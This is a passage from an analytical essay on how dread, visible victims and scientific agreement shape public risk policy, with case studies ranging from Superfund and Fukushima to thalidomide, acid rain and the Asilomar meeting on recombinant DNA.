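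Later researchers found benefits to infants and children that a count of cancers does not include. In *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (2011), Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti compared births within 2 kilometres of a site with births 2 to 5 kilometres away, before and after clean-up, in five states. They estimated that clean-ups reduced congenital anomalies among the nearer births by roughly 20 to 25 per cent. Heather Klemick and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Superfund Cleanups and Children's Lead Exposure* (2020). For children within 2 kilometres of a site contaminated with lead, clean-up lowered the risk of elevated blood lead by 13 to 26 per cent.

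These studies show that Kuran and Sunstein were too quick to generalise about "unthreatening waste dumps". Some sites were harming children and others posed almost no risk, and public dread of dumps didn't help tell them apart. The studies don't establish that the programme as a whole was worth its cost.

### Do people get the numbers wrong?

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman argues in *Priorities for Preventive Action* that public priorities mostly reflect values, rather than the errors of judgement assumed in explanations based on probability neglect and cascades. He surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 life-threatening risks, including all 69 that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015 and possible catastrophes such as nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid collisions.

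Friedman's respondents compared two risks at a time instead of rating each one on a scale. For example, they chose which of the two had killed more Americans in the past year. A risk's score was the share of its comparisons in which respondents chose it. Each person made 60 comparisons, 15 on each of four dimensions that a computer picked at random from nine. Two of the nine measured priorities for federal spending. The others were deaths, overall harm, unfairness to the victims, the government's responsibility, potential for a disastrous year, likelihood of getting worse, and worry.

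Respondents knew a good deal about how many deaths each risk caused. They got 72 per cent of the comparisons of deaths right, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths across the 100 risks was 0.82. But they gave deaths little weight when setting priorities. In a regression that predicted a risk's spending priority from its other scores, the coefficient was 0.41 for unfairness, 0.34 for government responsibility and only 0.11 for harm. Harm alone accounted for about a third of the variation in priorities, and adding unfairness and responsibility raised this to 83 per cent. The pattern was similar among Republicans and Democrats, and among people with and without degrees.

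Respondents ranked terrorism third in priority but 51st in perceived deadliness, close to bicycle accidents and tornadoes. They ranked it second both for unfairness and for the government's duty to protect people. Support for heavy counter-terrorism spending apparently doesn't come from a belief that terrorists kill more Americans than car crashes do.

This weakens the claim that dread "distorts" priorities. If voters believe that a government owes people more protection from murder than from falls, spending more per life on terrorism is a choice they are entitled to make. But Friedman's results don't rule out a role for dread. In a follow-up survey, people tended to justify their judgements of unfairness by saying that victims had no control, were harmed deliberately, or suffered extreme pain. Psychologists also include lack of control and horror in their definition of dread. Friedman may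 have found which parts of dread matter for spending, since disaster potential added little in his main regression once he accounted for the other scores. He also acknowledges that the survey shows only correlations, and that people may appeal to fairness to defend policies they support for other reasons.

His method is also limited, because comparing pairs shows whether people put risks in the right order but not whether they know how large the risks are. Someone could correctly place reactor accidents near the bottom of the list and still overestimate the deaths they cause a thousandfold.

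Values can justify spending more on one hazard than on another, but not spending on a measure that doesn't work. Zeckhauser and Sunstein mention that airport screening has often missed weapons in tests. A voter who considers terrorism uniquely unjust has more reason than other voters to object to these failures. Effort can therefore be poorly targeted even when judged by the public's own values.

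People badly misjudge how many deaths some hazards cause. Friedman counts air pollution among the risks that kill far more than 10,000 Americans a year, but respondents ranked it only 63rd for deaths. They still ranked it sixth in priority, well ahead of nuclear meltdowns, which came 49th. After the Fukushima accident, two countries did the opposite and put reducing nuclear risk ahead of reducing air pollution.

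### Leaving nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Within about fourteen months Japan had taken all its reactors out of service. Germany immediately shut almost half of its nuclear plants and decided to close the rest by 2022. Both countries had to replace the lost electricity or use less.

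After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38 per cent in the regions that had relied on reactors most. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used the differences between regions to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28 per cent of the population, so the national total would be higher. For comparison, they cite 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation around the plant. Forecasts of radiation deaths were much lower.

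The government also urged people to save electricity, and Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), found that these campaigns increased deaths on extremely hot days. That makes it harder to say how much harm came from the change in prices, though deaths from the campaigns also count as harm from the shutdown. The comparison with the accident is complicated too, because the evacuation was itself a precaution and some of it may have been unnecessary. A better defence of Japan's decision is that in 2011 nobody could be sure the other coastal reactors would survive a similar wave. Pausing for inspection provided valuable information, but leaving most of the reactors idle for years afterwards is harder to justify.

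The best estimate for Germany comes from *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), which used machine learning on hourly power plant records to estimate how the electricity system would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly through deaths from air pollution caused by burning fossil fuels.

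Some sources still give higher figures. The paper's 2019 draft put the cost at about $12 billion a year, and Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a blog post, repeated the draft's estimate of 1,100 excess deaths annually. The published range should replace the draft's total. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by a campaign group that supports nuclear power, estimates 24,000 premature deaths, or about 1,600 a year over the fifteen years since 2011. WePlanet applied general health factors to the extra coal, a cruder method than modelling each hour's supply.

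Closing the reactors did reduce the risk of an accident, but Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate that risk or its cost to think the phase-out worthwhile. If a severe accident would cost €300 billion, the closed reactors would have needed roughly a 1 per cent chance of one every year for the avoided risk to offset even €3 billion a year in phase-out costs. That is one accident per century from a small group of plants, and the world's record is much better than that. The result would be different if an accident cost several trillion euros, and no data can settle how bad the worst case is.

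Another objection is that the draft probably overstates the increase in carbon dioxide. It attributed 36 million extra tonnes a year to the phase-out, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*. But the European Union caps total emissions from power stations, so some of the extra carbon dioxide from German coal was probably offset by lower emissions elsewhere. The cap does not cover the fine particles that cause most of the deaths, so this objection affects only the smaller part of the cost.

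Fear of Fukushima also explains only part of the phase-out. A German government had already legislated to end nuclear power in 2002. Angela Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then cancelled the extension a few months later, after the accident, and closed several plants at once. Without Fukushima, Germany might well have left nuclear power anyway, only later. The four large groups that owned the reactors had limited reason to fight over what replaced nuclear power, because they also owned coal plants, as Toulouse School of Economics points out, and their customers paid about $1.6 billion a year more for electricity.

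### Amount more than direction

Dread predicts fairly well how much effort people will demand. Psychometric studies found that people wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more, and alarm over Love Canal helped Congress create a programme that lasted for decades. But dread is not enough by itself to produce such effort, since France and Britain kept their reactors running after the accident at Fukushima.

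Dread has a worse record at directing effort to the right hazards. It draws effort towards hazards that strangers impose on people who cannot control them, and many voters would defend that preference. But a dreaded hazard can be large or small, and dread gives little guidance on what to do about it. The obvious response to ozone depletion was to stop using CFCs, and the replacements were much less harmful. Closing reactors was the obvious response to fear of nuclear power, but in Germany coal replaced much of their output. In 2011, when the reactors were still available, governments could have estimated how many deaths the extra coal would cause, but the public was not asking about coal.

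## What do visible victims change?

Love Canal had children with burns and families whom reporters could interview. Air pollution kills far more Americans, but nobody can identify the individual victims. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the death of a particular person moves people in a way that a statistical death does not. Psychologists have since tested whether people give more to a victim they can identify, and their best-known results have held up poorly. The evidence is stronger that news coverage of victims changes what governments do.

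### Experiments on giving

In *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey. The money came with a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children for a food crisis in Africa. Some letters contained statistics about hunger, and others had a photograph and short description of one little girl. People who read about the girl gave an average of $2.83, compared with $1.17 for those who read the statistics.

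Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people respond more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The lesson narrowed the gap between the two appeals by reducing donations to the girl, which averaged $1.36 in this group. Donations in response to the statistics stayed about the same, at $1.26.

The effect looks much weaker across the whole literature. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which would explain 0.25% of the variation in giving. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later reanalysed these results, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, and the average correlation fell to 0.002. They also repeated the experiment with the little girl and found no effect, according to FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness*. Another team tested 1,835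 Americans in a repeat of a similar 2005 experiment and also found no effect.

Both repeats asked people to imagine giving money, whereas Small and colleagues used real dollars, so the repeats are not exact tests. But the largest study in Lee and Feeley's collection, with 12,802 participants, also found almost no effect. A related claim, that people help less as the number of victims grows, has more support. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples totaling 13,259 people, found this pattern, though the repeat with 1,835 Americans did not.

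A photograph may still raise donations in some appeals, but probably not by much. Famous cases of generosity involved more than a photograph. Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a Texas well in 1987, received over $700,000 from the public after two days of intense news coverage. An experiment using a letter in a student centre cannot reproduce that coverage.

### How coverage affects American disaster relief

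It is hard to tell whether news coverage causes governments to act. Worse disasters get more coverage and more aid, so the two would be correlated even if officials ignored the news. Officials may also alert reporters to a crisis they already plan to help with.

Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, avoided this problem by looking at what else was in the news. In 1998 a storm in India killed 250 people. American television covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which releases federal aid. In May 1999 another Indian storm killed 278 people, but it struck on the day a student shot six classmates near Atlanta. The networks did not cover the storm, and the US government gave its victims no relief.

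Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002, using two measures of competing news. The first was how much the days after a disaster overlapped with the Olympic Games. The second was the average number of minutes that network news programmes gave to their top three items over the 40 days after the disaster. Neither measure has any obvious connection with how badly people abroad need help, and neither varied with the number of people killed or affected. The comparisons also controlled for country, type of disaster, year and month.

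They then estimated that an extra 2.4 minutes spent on the top three news items lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by about 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by about 3. If competing news affects relief only by pushing the disaster off the air, coverage itself raises the chance of relief by about 75 percentage points (3 divided by 4). Using a fuller version of their model, they estimated 68 points.

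That large effect applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news only on quiet news days. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raises the chance of relief by at most 16 percentage points, because the worst disasters get help anyway and many small ones never do.

The estimate could be misleading if big stories distract officials as well as reporters. But it hardly changed when Eisensee and Strömberg dropped the busiest third of news periods in each year, which counts against this explanation. The evidence that coverage increases relief is much better than the evidence about how much, because the standard error is 25 points and the Olympics measure alone gives an effect of 110 points, which is impossible if taken literally.

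Some kinds of disaster also attract far more coverage than others. Allowing for differences in death tolls and location, Eisensee and Strömberg calculated that 38,920 people would have to die in a food shortage to get the same expected coverage as one death in a volcanic disaster. The simple coverage rates are a safer guide than this figure, which comes from only 38 food shortages and 102 volcanic disasters and is very sensitive to error. In their estimates, a tenfold rise in deaths adds only about ten percentage points to the chance of coverage, so an error of ten points in the measured gap between volcanoes and food shortages would make the figure about ten times too large or too small.

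| Disaster | Share covered by US network news | Share receiving US relief |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | About 30% | 21% |
| Volcano | About 30% | 27% |
| Drought | Under 5% | 30% |
| Food shortage | Under 5% | 13% |
| Epidemic | Under 5% | 12% |

Droughts received relief about as often as volcanic disasters despite hardly appearing on television, so coverage is not the only thing that influences officials' decisions. But the average drought in the data killed more than 18,000 people, while the average volcanic disaster killed about 850. Based on deaths alone, droughts should have received relief much more often than volcanic disasters.

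News media still favour sudden events. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, used 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries to measure coverage of 3,769 disasters since 2016. In the three days after an earthquake, foreign media reported on the affected country 7.4 per cent more than usual. The increase was 2.9 per cent for technological disasters such as transport accidents, 2.1 per cent for wildfires and 1.3 per cent for storms. They found no reliable increase for floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. A three-day window works well for earthquakes but can miss coverage of droughts, which have no clear first day, and extending it to a week on either side only partly solves this.

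Coverage rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people, but it also depended on who the victims were. Fetzer and Garg's model predicts that German media would respond to a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh about as much as to one that killed 43 in Italy.

The two studies add to the laboratory work by showing that people who die in a slow disaster are less likely to become visible at all, and that visibility can determine who gets help in borderline cases. Neither study tests whether a named victim matters more than a count of the dead.

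### Why relief attracts more money than prevention

People who respond to news of a disaster can give help that isn't needed. Loewenstein and Small report that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans gave much more blood even though demand had not risen, and a large surplus went to waste. Visible victims may cause a more expensive problem by drawing money towards relief after a disaster rather than towards preventing the next one.

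*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose, by about 0.8 percentage points for an increase from $1 to $10 per person. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, brought no detectable gain.

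Government spending followed a similar pattern. Relief spending rose with the damage a county suffered, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the growing focus on relief was partly a response to critics, who had concentrated on the government's failure to help victims after the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

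Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness. Raising it by 1 per cent over two presidential terms cost about $6.7 million and reduced disaster damage in the following term by 0.105 per cent, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in a single term. Flood barriers last longer than four years, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less today, so Healy and Malhotra reduced the savings by about a third for each term that passes. Over all future terms, each dollar spent saves roughly $15.

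This figure is an average for the projects the government chose to fund, and the next project it funded would probably save less. The standard error on the damage estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. Even $3 would be a good return, so the government was probably spending too little on preparedness.

Voters may not be to blame for that. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed more than 2,900 Americans in 2021 and ran a second survey in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). When people had to choose, 69 per cent preferred prevention and 20 per cent preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). A majority wanted to spend more on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. Survey respondents don't have to pay for the prevention they favour, but voters also passed ballot measures on disaster prevention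 as often as they passed other measures.

These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because voters may want prevention but seldom hear about it. Relief comes just after a disaster, when reporters have victims to interview, whereas a flood barrier that works gives them little to report. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, which would give legislators little reason to publicise prevention.

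Sympathy for victims may explain only part of the political advantage of relief. Healy and Malhotra found that payments made directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Some voters were probably just rewarding the government for sending them money.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Victims can also lead to permanent rules. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in Europe and Australia gave patients thalidomide as a sedative and for morning sickness. It caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it. In the worst cases, hands and feet grew directly from the shoulders and hips.

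The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence. Merrell withdrew the application after the link to birth defects emerged in Germany and Australia. *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) counts 12 American victims.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug companies since about 1960. He wanted to shorten their patents, lower their prices and make them prove that their products worked, but he had made little progress. He then persuaded the press to take up thalidomide. The victims were babies, and Friedman's survey suggests that voters prioritize harms they consider unfair. Within weeks President Kennedy went from opposing Kefauver's bill to calling it too weak. Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments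 in 1962, without the limits on patents and prices.

The main new requirement in the 1962 rules was proof that a drug works. Thalidomide did work, both as a sedative and against morning sickness, but it was unsafe. Since 1938, companies had needed to show that new drugs were safe, and Kelsey was applying that law when she held up thalidomide's application. Hooper and Henderson quote two drug researchers who think that even the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. Tests on the usual laboratory rodents did not reveal the danger, and clinical trials of the time were too small to detect it reliably.

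Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors to try on their patients, with hardly any federal oversight. The 1962 law tightened control of experimental drugs and generally required patients' consent. It also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Hooper and Henderson, both critics of the FDA, therefore go too far when they conclude that the law had almost nothing to do with the tragedy.

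The 1938 law also responded to victims, and it fit their case more closely than the 1962 law did. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. Nobody had tested the mixture for toxicity, so Congress required evidence of safety before sale. The main remedy in 1962 came from a bill that Kefauver had written for other reasons. The Superfund law also drew on work that EPA had begun before Love Canal became famous. Congress may pass whatever proposal is ready when victims suddenly make legislation possible.

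The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that requiring proof of a drug's effectiveness had done more harm than good. The number of new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before, fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 in 1963–70. According to Hooper and Henderson, approvals after 1962 were 61 per cent below what Peltzman projected they should have been. He compared the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market with the value of the effective drugs that Americans never got, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) puts his estimate of the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in preventable sickness and death.

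Economists who compared the United States with Britain found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen in both countries, though by less in Britain. The law was therefore probably responsible for only part of the American decline. Defenders of the law also pointed out that a simple count gives a minor variation on an existing pill the same weight as a breakthrough, and argued that important new drugs were still arriving at much the same rate.

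Peltzman thought the law had not even reduced the share of ineffective drugs. Yet the government eventually judged about three in ten products ineffective when it reviewed those it had approved on safety alone between 1938 and 1962. Patients had been paying for these products and sometimes taking them instead of something better. Hooper and Henderson also blame the law for development costs, which rose from $179 million per approved drug in the 1970s to $2.56 billion by the early 2010s. But a requirement from 1962 cannot by itself explain why costs were still rising fifty years later.

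Peltzman's criticism had little effect on the law, and companies must still prove that their drugs work. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes an "exceedingly chilly reception" for studies of this kind. People who die because a useful drug arrives late are victims too, but they rarely know which drug would have saved them, so politicians had little reason to fear their anger until patient groups began to press for faster approval.

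### Hazards that have no victims until it is too late

American babies escaped thalidomide partly because Kelsey's delay gave the United States time to learn from the harm to babies in Europe and Australia. Harm in one place can serve as a warning elsewhere only if it appears quickly and is distinctive enough for doctors to find the cause while other people can still avoid it. The birth defects thalidomide caused appeared within months and were otherwise rare. A cancer that develops thirty years after exposure gives much less warning, and a catastrophe that strikes everywhere at once may give none.

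Smaller accidents could produce visible victims before a catastrophe does, but the response might suit only smaller accidents. For example, if harm that AI systems have already done leads to new rules, those rules will reduce catastrophic risk only to the extent that the existing harm and the catastrophic risk share a cause or a remedy. Relief is also a poor substitute for prevention when a disaster could kill most of the people who would provide the relief.

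Governments can act on a hazard that has no visible victims, as they did when they signed the ozone treaty based on measurements and projections. When a hazard has not yet hurt anyone, officials have only this kind of evidence, and they have to decide whether to believe the people who produce it.

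## Must scientists agree first?

Scientists can agree that a hazard exists without agreeing on what causes it, and they can agree on both without agreeing on what to do. Politicians who want to wait for "the science" seldom specify which kind of agreement they mean. Governments signed the ozone treaty before scientists agreed on what caused the Antarctic hole. For most of the 1980s, the US government refused to limit acid rain, although scientists broadly agreed on its cause.

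### Acid rain before the research programme

Coal-fired power plants give off sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid in the air and comes down in rain, snow or dust, sometimes hundreds of miles away. Between 1976 and 1981, scientists in the United States, Canada and Europe published at least seven assessments of the problem. They agreed that most of the acid came from human activity and travelled long distances, and they broadly agreed that it was harming lakes and streams. They disagreed about whether anyone could trace the acid in a given area to particular sources, and none found good evidence of damage to forests.

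Governments responded differently to this evidence. West Germany opposed binding cuts until the early 1980s, when the public became alarmed about dying forests. It then limited emissions from large power plants, even though forest damage was the least certain part of the science. In 1985 Canada and many European countries signed an agreement to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels. The United States and Britain, whose pollution drifted over Canada and Scandinavia, did not sign.

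In 1980 Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which gave some 20 federal bodies ten years to study the causes and effects of acid rain and identify remedies. David Schindler, an ecologist working in Canada, wrote in *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* (1992) that officials under President Reagan used the slogan "not enough is known" both to justify lavish research funding and to delay controls. He added that the slogan suited American scientists who wanted grants.

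### Half a billion dollars of research

NAPAP cost between $500 million and $570 million, depending on who was counting. An eight-year Norwegian programme had cost $16 million.

According to Reason's *No Pap* (1990), NAPAP's findings contained something to upset everyone. Industrial pollution had caused most of the acidification of eastern lakes and streams, but only 4 per cent of the lakes in the sample were acidic, and NAPAP found no evidence of harm to crops. The detailed reports that Schindler read were more worrying. Many populations of trout and other fish in the north-east had disappeared. Fossil algae in lake mud showed that many lakes in New York's Adirondack mountains had become more acidic during the twentieth century, and the timing fit acid rain better than changes in land use.

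How bad the problem looked depended on the definition of a damaged lake. Scientists measure acidity on the pH scale, where a fall of one unit means ten times as much acid. NAPAP's interim summary in 1987 counted lakes as damaged only if their pH was below 5, although earlier studies had found harm to wildlife beginning at 6. Schindler's team had deliberately lowered the pH of one lake from 6.5 to 5.05 and estimated that it would lose about a third of its species, but that lake was undamaged by NAPAP's definition. Canada's environment minister called the summary "voodoo science", and a NAPAP representative later retracted it before Congress. The final report used a threshold of 6.

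NAPAP published its final assessment in 1991, a year after Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. Drafts had appeared earlier, and both supporters and critics of steep emission cuts embraced the final draft, according to the Bangor Daily News article *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster*. Legislators still lacked a good comparison of what different policies would cost and achieve. *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) attributes this to NAPAP's early decision to disband its policy analysis group and spend the money on other research. NAPAP delivered its first assessment two years late and never produced the next two. Its oversight board concluded that scientific interest had set the priorities and that assessment had received less than a tenth of the money.

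Most reviewers praised NAPAP's science but complained about its usefulness. Schindler thought the science was sometimes very good but not worth $570 million. Herrick and Jamieson (1995), in *The Social Construction of Acid-Rain*, worry that analysts who treat NAPAP as a textbook failure are drawing the wrong lessons from it. Some of NAPAP's computer models did help indirectly with the 1990 law.

Pielke and Betsill contrast NAPAP with the 1977 law on ozone, in which Congress decided in advance how much evidence would require EPA to regulate. When the agency stalled under Reagan, an environmental group sued it, and in a 1985 settlement EPA agreed to support the international negotiations. The 1980 law on acid rain had no comparable requirement, so opponents of controls could keep asking for more research.

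### What the 1990 law achieved

Congress acted once the politics had changed. George H. W. Bush had promised during his campaign to reduce acid rain, and in 1989 a senator from Maine, where acid rain fell, replaced a senator from coal-producing West Virginia as majority leader. The 1990 law gave power plants a limited number of permits to emit sulphur dioxide and let them trade the permits, so that the plants with the cheapest ways to cut emissions would cut the most. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that officials had no credible estimates of the benefits of different limits. They chose a limit near the point where further cuts would become much more expensive, and made it strict enough to satisfy environmental groups.

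Power plants cut their sulphur dioxide emissions from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while generating 25 per cent more electricity from coal. By 2010 emissions were down to 5.1 million tons. Besides the law, cheaper rail freight also helped, by making low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana attractive to plants further east. EPA attributes a total fall of more than 95 per cent partly to later rules and changes in the energy industry. Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, reports that emissions from coal plants rose by 18 per cent in 2025, to 705,000 tons, still less than a twentieth of what power plants emitted in 1990.

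Schmalensee and Stavins put the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and its costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95 per cent of the benefits are to human health, because sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people breathe in. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had expected, and the ecological benefits alone may not have covered the costs. They conclude that the government did "the right thing for the wrong reason". They overstate slightly when they call the health benefits completely unanticipated, since some researchers had already linked sulphate particles to deaths by 1970. But Congress did not include human health among the nine areas of work it listed for NAPAP, so NAPAP's scientists could have agreed completely about lakes and still missed most of the harm.

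On these figures, delaying the full programme by one year would cost at least $57 billion in net benefits, about a hundred times what NAPAP spent in a decade. Waiting for agreement can therefore cost far more than the research does. Nobody could have known these figures in 1985, and Reagan might have blocked controls anyway.

### A pause without agreement on the danger

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off some of these experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or add DNA from tumour viruses. The technique had not hurt anyone. The signatories could describe how a bacterium carrying a cancer gene might escape and infect people, but not estimate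 how likely this was. Many scientists protested, yet all observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, on the California coast, with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the meeting "contentious and grueling". James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the pause without new restrictions, but most participants agreed that research should resume under strict guidelines. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, made such guidelines a condition of its grants and prohibited the experiments it considered most dangerous.

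Participants could agree on the plan without agreeing on the size of the danger. It matched precautions to the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and called for bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside a laboratory. Researchers could test whether the bacteria really died. Someone who thought the danger imaginary would lose some time and money but could keep working.

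Other circumstances helped. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and in the United States most of them depended on NIH. Lawyers warned participants that scientists might be liable for accidents, and many feared that Congress would write harsher rules if they did not write their own. Hardly any industry existed to object, though this was changing. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and commercial hopes. Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause. The NIH rules did not bind private companies.

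NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s and had removed most of them by the early 1980s. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded in 1977 that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to start an epidemic. Government scientists then put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into these bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that they were far less infectious than the virus itself. Nobody reported an illness caused by recombinant DNA. Commercial pressure also grew as universities and new companies saw that the technique might make money. The restrictions probably delayed research by two or three years at most, which was a small sacrifice for learning how dangerous the work was.

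Historians such as Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright have criticised the organisers for treating the problem as one of laboratory accidents. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told participants at the start that they would not discuss biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. Most participants were molecular biologists with a stake in the research, and laboratory technicians and neighbours had no say. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents examined it.

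The decision to leave out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then building a secret programme that tried to engineer more dangerous germs. A meeting of biologists could hardly have stopped the programme. The narrow agenda also helped the meeting succeed, since people who couldn't agree on the chance of an accident were unlikely to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering in four days.

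### Telling people that experts agree

Campaigners who publicise scientific agreement, and companies that spread doubt about it, both assume that such agreement affects what the public will support. Psychologists have tested this mostly with climate change. For *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97 per cent of climate scientists think humans are causing climate change. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, and the researchers argued that this increased support for action. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reanalysed their data and found that support did not differ significantly between people who had and had not seen the message.

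Later studies mostly support Kahan's view on policy. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In a test on 10,527 people in 27 countries, reported by Bojana Većkalov and colleagues in 2024, perceived agreement rose by 0.47 standard deviations and belief in climate change by about 0.1 or less, with no direct effect on support for public action. Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov found in 2016 that similar information didn't make Americans more willing to donate money either.

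Agreement may matter more when it concerns a remedy people can use themselves. In a Czech study published in 2022, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues told people that 90 per cent of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. The most common guess had been 50 per cent. Vaccination rose by about 4 percentage points, and the difference lasted at least nine months.

Open disagreement among experts can make people trust them less but be more cautious about the hazard. Michael Smithson found that people trust experts less when they give conflicting estimates than when they agree on an equally wide range. Laure Cabantous found that insurers charged more to cover a risk when experts' estimates conflicted.

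### When more research prolongs a dispute

Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar, doubts that research can settle disputes of this kind. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argues that nature is complicated enough to supply every side with sound facts, which he calls an "excess of objectivity". Training also influences which facts scientists consider important. When two researchers reported genes from modified crops in Mexican maize, genetic engineers attacked their laboratory methods, while an ecologist who saw the same flaws thought some of the work was well supported.

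Sarewitz also argues that controversy creates uncertainty. For more than a decade, government scientists estimated that 0.1 to 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through the rock at Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. After critics pushed the government to drill a tunnel and take samples, outside experts put the range at 1 to 30 millimetres. Sarewitz wants people to argue openly about their values and choose goals first, then decide what research would help. But the Yucca Mountain research was useful even though it widened the range, because it suggested that the old estimate was too low by perhaps a factor of ten.

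His argument fits much of the acid rain dispute. John Malanchuk, who helped write the chapter on lakes for the 1987 assessment, recalled that EPA and the Department of Energy argued over whether "most", "many" or "some" lakes were acidic. The question behind such arguments was whether coal-burning states should pay to protect lakes elsewhere. Congress settled it with a bargain, giving out valuable permits free to win support. But research did settle some questions, such as whether acid rain had changed the Adirondack lakes. A debate about values in 1980 would not have revealed how many people fine particles were killing.

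Recombinant DNA fits Sarewitz's argument less well, because research largely ended the dispute about accidents within about five years. It could do so because both sides could accept the same tests. Sarewitz could reply that the organisers had already set aside the questions about values, and that some of these came back later with genetically modified food. He cites surveys in which majorities in many European countries said they would not buy such food even if it were safe, cheaper and better for the environment, so no safety experiment would change their minds. Before paying for more research to end a dispute, a government could ask each side what result would change its position.

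### Agreement and aim

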